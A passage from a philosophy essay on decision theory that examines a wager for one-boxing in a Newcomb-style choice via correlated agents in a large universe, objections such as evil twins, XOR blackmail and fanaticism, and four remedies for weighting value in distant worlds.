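3. Suppose you have 1 per cent credence in the evidential theory and 99 per cent in the causal one. Multiplying each margin by your credence gives 0.088 for one box and 0.99 for both, so you should take both. The evidential margin would have to be 11.25 times larger to change that.
4. Now suppose that many people elsewhere in space and time face similar choices and reason as you do. If you take one box, that is evidence that they will too, and so that more people will be cured. You can't affect them, so the causal margin stays at 1.
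5. If your choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by only 1 percentage point, each adds 0.01 × 8.8, or 0.088 lives, to the evidential margin. With 1,025 such people, one box becomes the better choice.

MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is a modest requirement, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies how correlated agents with different values might compromise. It says that a similar wager may apply to taking such cooperation into account, given any nonzero credence in evidential theory.

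The figure of 1,025 assumes that a life elsewhere counts as much as one here. If it has a weight of *w*, the number required is 1,025/*w*. If ten million people were correlated with you to this degree, the wager would succeed for any weight above about 0.0001. For someone who had given distant lives a weight of 0 because nobody could do anything for them, the choice of box would now depend on that weight.

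The argument also needs the principle that people should hedge between decision theories, giving a theory more weight when more is at stake according to it. MacAskill and colleagues support this with two cases. In the first, a million doses depend on the prediction, and taking the second box gains you only a stick of gum. Most people would take one box. In the second, the extra box certainly contains a million doses, and only a stick of gum depends on the prediction. Most people would take both. Someone who always followed the same theory could not make both choices.

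Comparing the stakes requires a common scale. The two theories differ on which probabilities to use, but not on how good it is to save a life, so MacAskill and colleagues assign outcomes the same values under both.

### Objections to the wager

Hedging depends on a theory about how to act when unsure which decision theory is correct. If people can be unsure about that theory too, they need another one, and so on without end. They should also give some credence to the view that people should follow whichever theory they find most probable, which would rule out hedging. MacAskill and colleagues regard these as serious problems. They leave open whether people ought to hedge and argue only for what follows if they should.

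Another objection is that some of the correlated people may have opposite values. In one example, an evil twin whose decisions match yours gives his winnings to an "anti-charity" that undoes the work of your charity. If his prizes are half the size of yours, the evidential margin falls from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal margin stays at $10,000. With enough evil twins, you should take both boxes under evidential theory, because taking only one would be evidence that they had all won.

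MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and evil twins almost exactly balanced. But an imbalance helps you decide only if you know which group is larger. If you think a large surplus of good twins is as likely as an equally large surplus of evil ones, the expected effects cancel. A defender can answer that you know of at least one person with your values and way of reasoning, yourself, and that evolution probably produces more creatures who prefer happiness to suffering than the reverse.

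That is a reason to expect more good twins than evil ones, but the result is sensitive to the proportion. With ten million correlated people, the wager favours taking one box if 50.01 per cent are good twins and both boxes if 49.99 per cent are. Few people could defend an estimate that precise, so someone who picked 50.01 per cent would again be relying on an arbitrary number. A confident estimate of 60 per cent would not have this problem.

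Critics may also deny that evidential decision theory deserves any credence. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that it recommends irrationally managing the news, though they don't think Newcomb's problem shows this. XOR Blackmail is a more vivid example. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes that he has sent his letter because either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. Paying is evidence that there are no termites, so she should pay according to evidential decision theory, although paying doesn't affect whether there are any. In *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies*, Heighn calls this perhaps the clearest counterexample to the theory.

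Rejecting evidential theory would not defeat the wager, however. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the wager works equally well with functional decision theory, which uses something like the logical standard of control and implies that one should not pay the blackmailer. To reject the wager, a critic would need to be almost certain that no such standard is correct.

A broader worry is that this pattern of argument could justify too much. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers people who weigh moral theories by credence and stakes. A theory with high enough stakes will dominate their decisions, however little they believe it. Anyone can invent such theories, and some of them will recommend opposite acts. The wager has more support than most such inventions, because philosophers have argued for evidential theory on other grounds, but this doesn't settle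 how to treat the rest.

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of you, and ordinary arithmetic gives the same infinite number of cures whichever box they take. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish the options by comparing their expected value in larger and larger regions centred on you. Under that rule, any credence in evidential theory above zero is enough for the wager to work. But the rule depends on where people are, so moving them can reverse its ranking, as in Bostrom's hotel. Rules that avoid this seem to leave many infinite worlds incomparable, so the wager is better supported in a large finite universe. This limitation matters because *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that the most likely way for the universe to be large enough is for it to be infinite.

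### Four remedies

Suppose the donor can defend any weight from 1 to a million, so her threshold of 100,000 lies within the range. She has four ways to proceed.

| Remedy | Result for the donor |
|---|---|
| Fix the weight before knowing what is reachable | Local project if she fixed it at 1, distant project if she fixed it at a million |
| Use the whole range and act only where it agrees | No verdict between the projects, though both are better than doing nothing |
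| Cap the weight, for example at 1,000 | Local project, because the distant one is worth at most 0.1 |
| Leave the weight open | A reported threshold, and a choice made on other grounds or postponed |

Fixing weights early stops a person from giving a world less weight because she can't reach it, or more because a project there appeals to her. It goes further than Kauppinen's principle, which binds people only to values they have acted on. It could also bring the philosopher and the inhabitant of the cheese world into agreement, if both chose their weights before learning where they lived and for the same reasons.

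The drawback is that she must commit when she knows least. If she set the weight at a million on a whim, she must give up 10 certain units for a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. She could allow revisions for reasons unrelated to reach, such as a new argument about whether simpler worlds matter more, but she would then have to distinguish those reasons from excuses.

Using a range of weights reflects her uncertainty more honestly than a single weight, and sometimes it is enough to settle the choice. If the distant project's chance were one in a billion, every weight in her range would favour the local one. But often a range doesn't settle the choice. Wilkinson notes that imprecise probabilities similarly leave many comparisons between gambles undetermined. The ends of the range can also be arbitrary, and her choice can depend on them. Lowering the top from a million to 90,000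 would settle it.

A range can also permit a series of choices that is bad on every weight. The donor may swap the local project worth 10 for the distant one, because which is better depends on the weight she uses. If someone then offers her a local project worth 5, the threshold is 50,000 and the ranking again depends on the weight, so she may accept. She ends up with 5 when she could have kept 10. She can avoid this by choosing a plan for both decisions at once, but only if she expects the second offer.

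Capping only the weight may not limit a distant world's influence. With a weight of 1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion units is still worth 10 million. The donor would have to cap the total value a world can contribute. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the drawback of such a limit with a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers her ten years with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

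A cap lets her stop, but it implies that at some point no increase in happy years, however large, could justify a tiny extra risk. Without a cap, she must accept fanaticism or deny that "better than" is transitive.

Like other ways of avoiding fanaticism, caps make choices depend on what already exists. If the cap is a million units and a world already contains 999,995, a project that adds 100 counts for only 5. Beckstead and Thomas object to caps for this reason, but Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that uncapped views also have trouble with separability. Lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on how many tosses a coin takes to land heads. Lotteries X and Y have the same chances but one fewer life in each prize, so W is better than either. If value is separable, running W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and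 Y there.

Russell then links the prizes with an extra coin flip. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice W's prize, and on tails they swap. Together, X and Y always produce as many lives as two copies of W, so the same result would have to be better than itself. He concludes that every consistent view is very strange. That weakens the case against caps, but they remain just as arbitrary.

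Any doubt about the cap brings part of the problem back. Baker argues that a cap on value does not protect people who give some credence to a theory without one. Suppose the donor thinks the cap of 1,000 is probably right. Without it, the distant world would have a weight of a billion and the distant project would be worth 100,000, so a credence of 0.01 per cent in the uncapped view would be enough for her to choose that project. Rescaling the theories to give them equal influence would prevent this, but Baker objects that it makes decisions insensitive to how much is at stake.

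Leaving the weight open has no downside while the three conditions for harmlessness hold, and it avoids a false number that someone might later rely on. When the conditions fail, leaving it open is still reasonable if the donor can wait and expects to learn something, such as a better estimate of the one-in-a-million chance. But she may lose the local project's 10 units by waiting. If she has to decide on Friday and funds the local project, she has acted as if the weight were no more than 100,000, even if her report leaves it blank.
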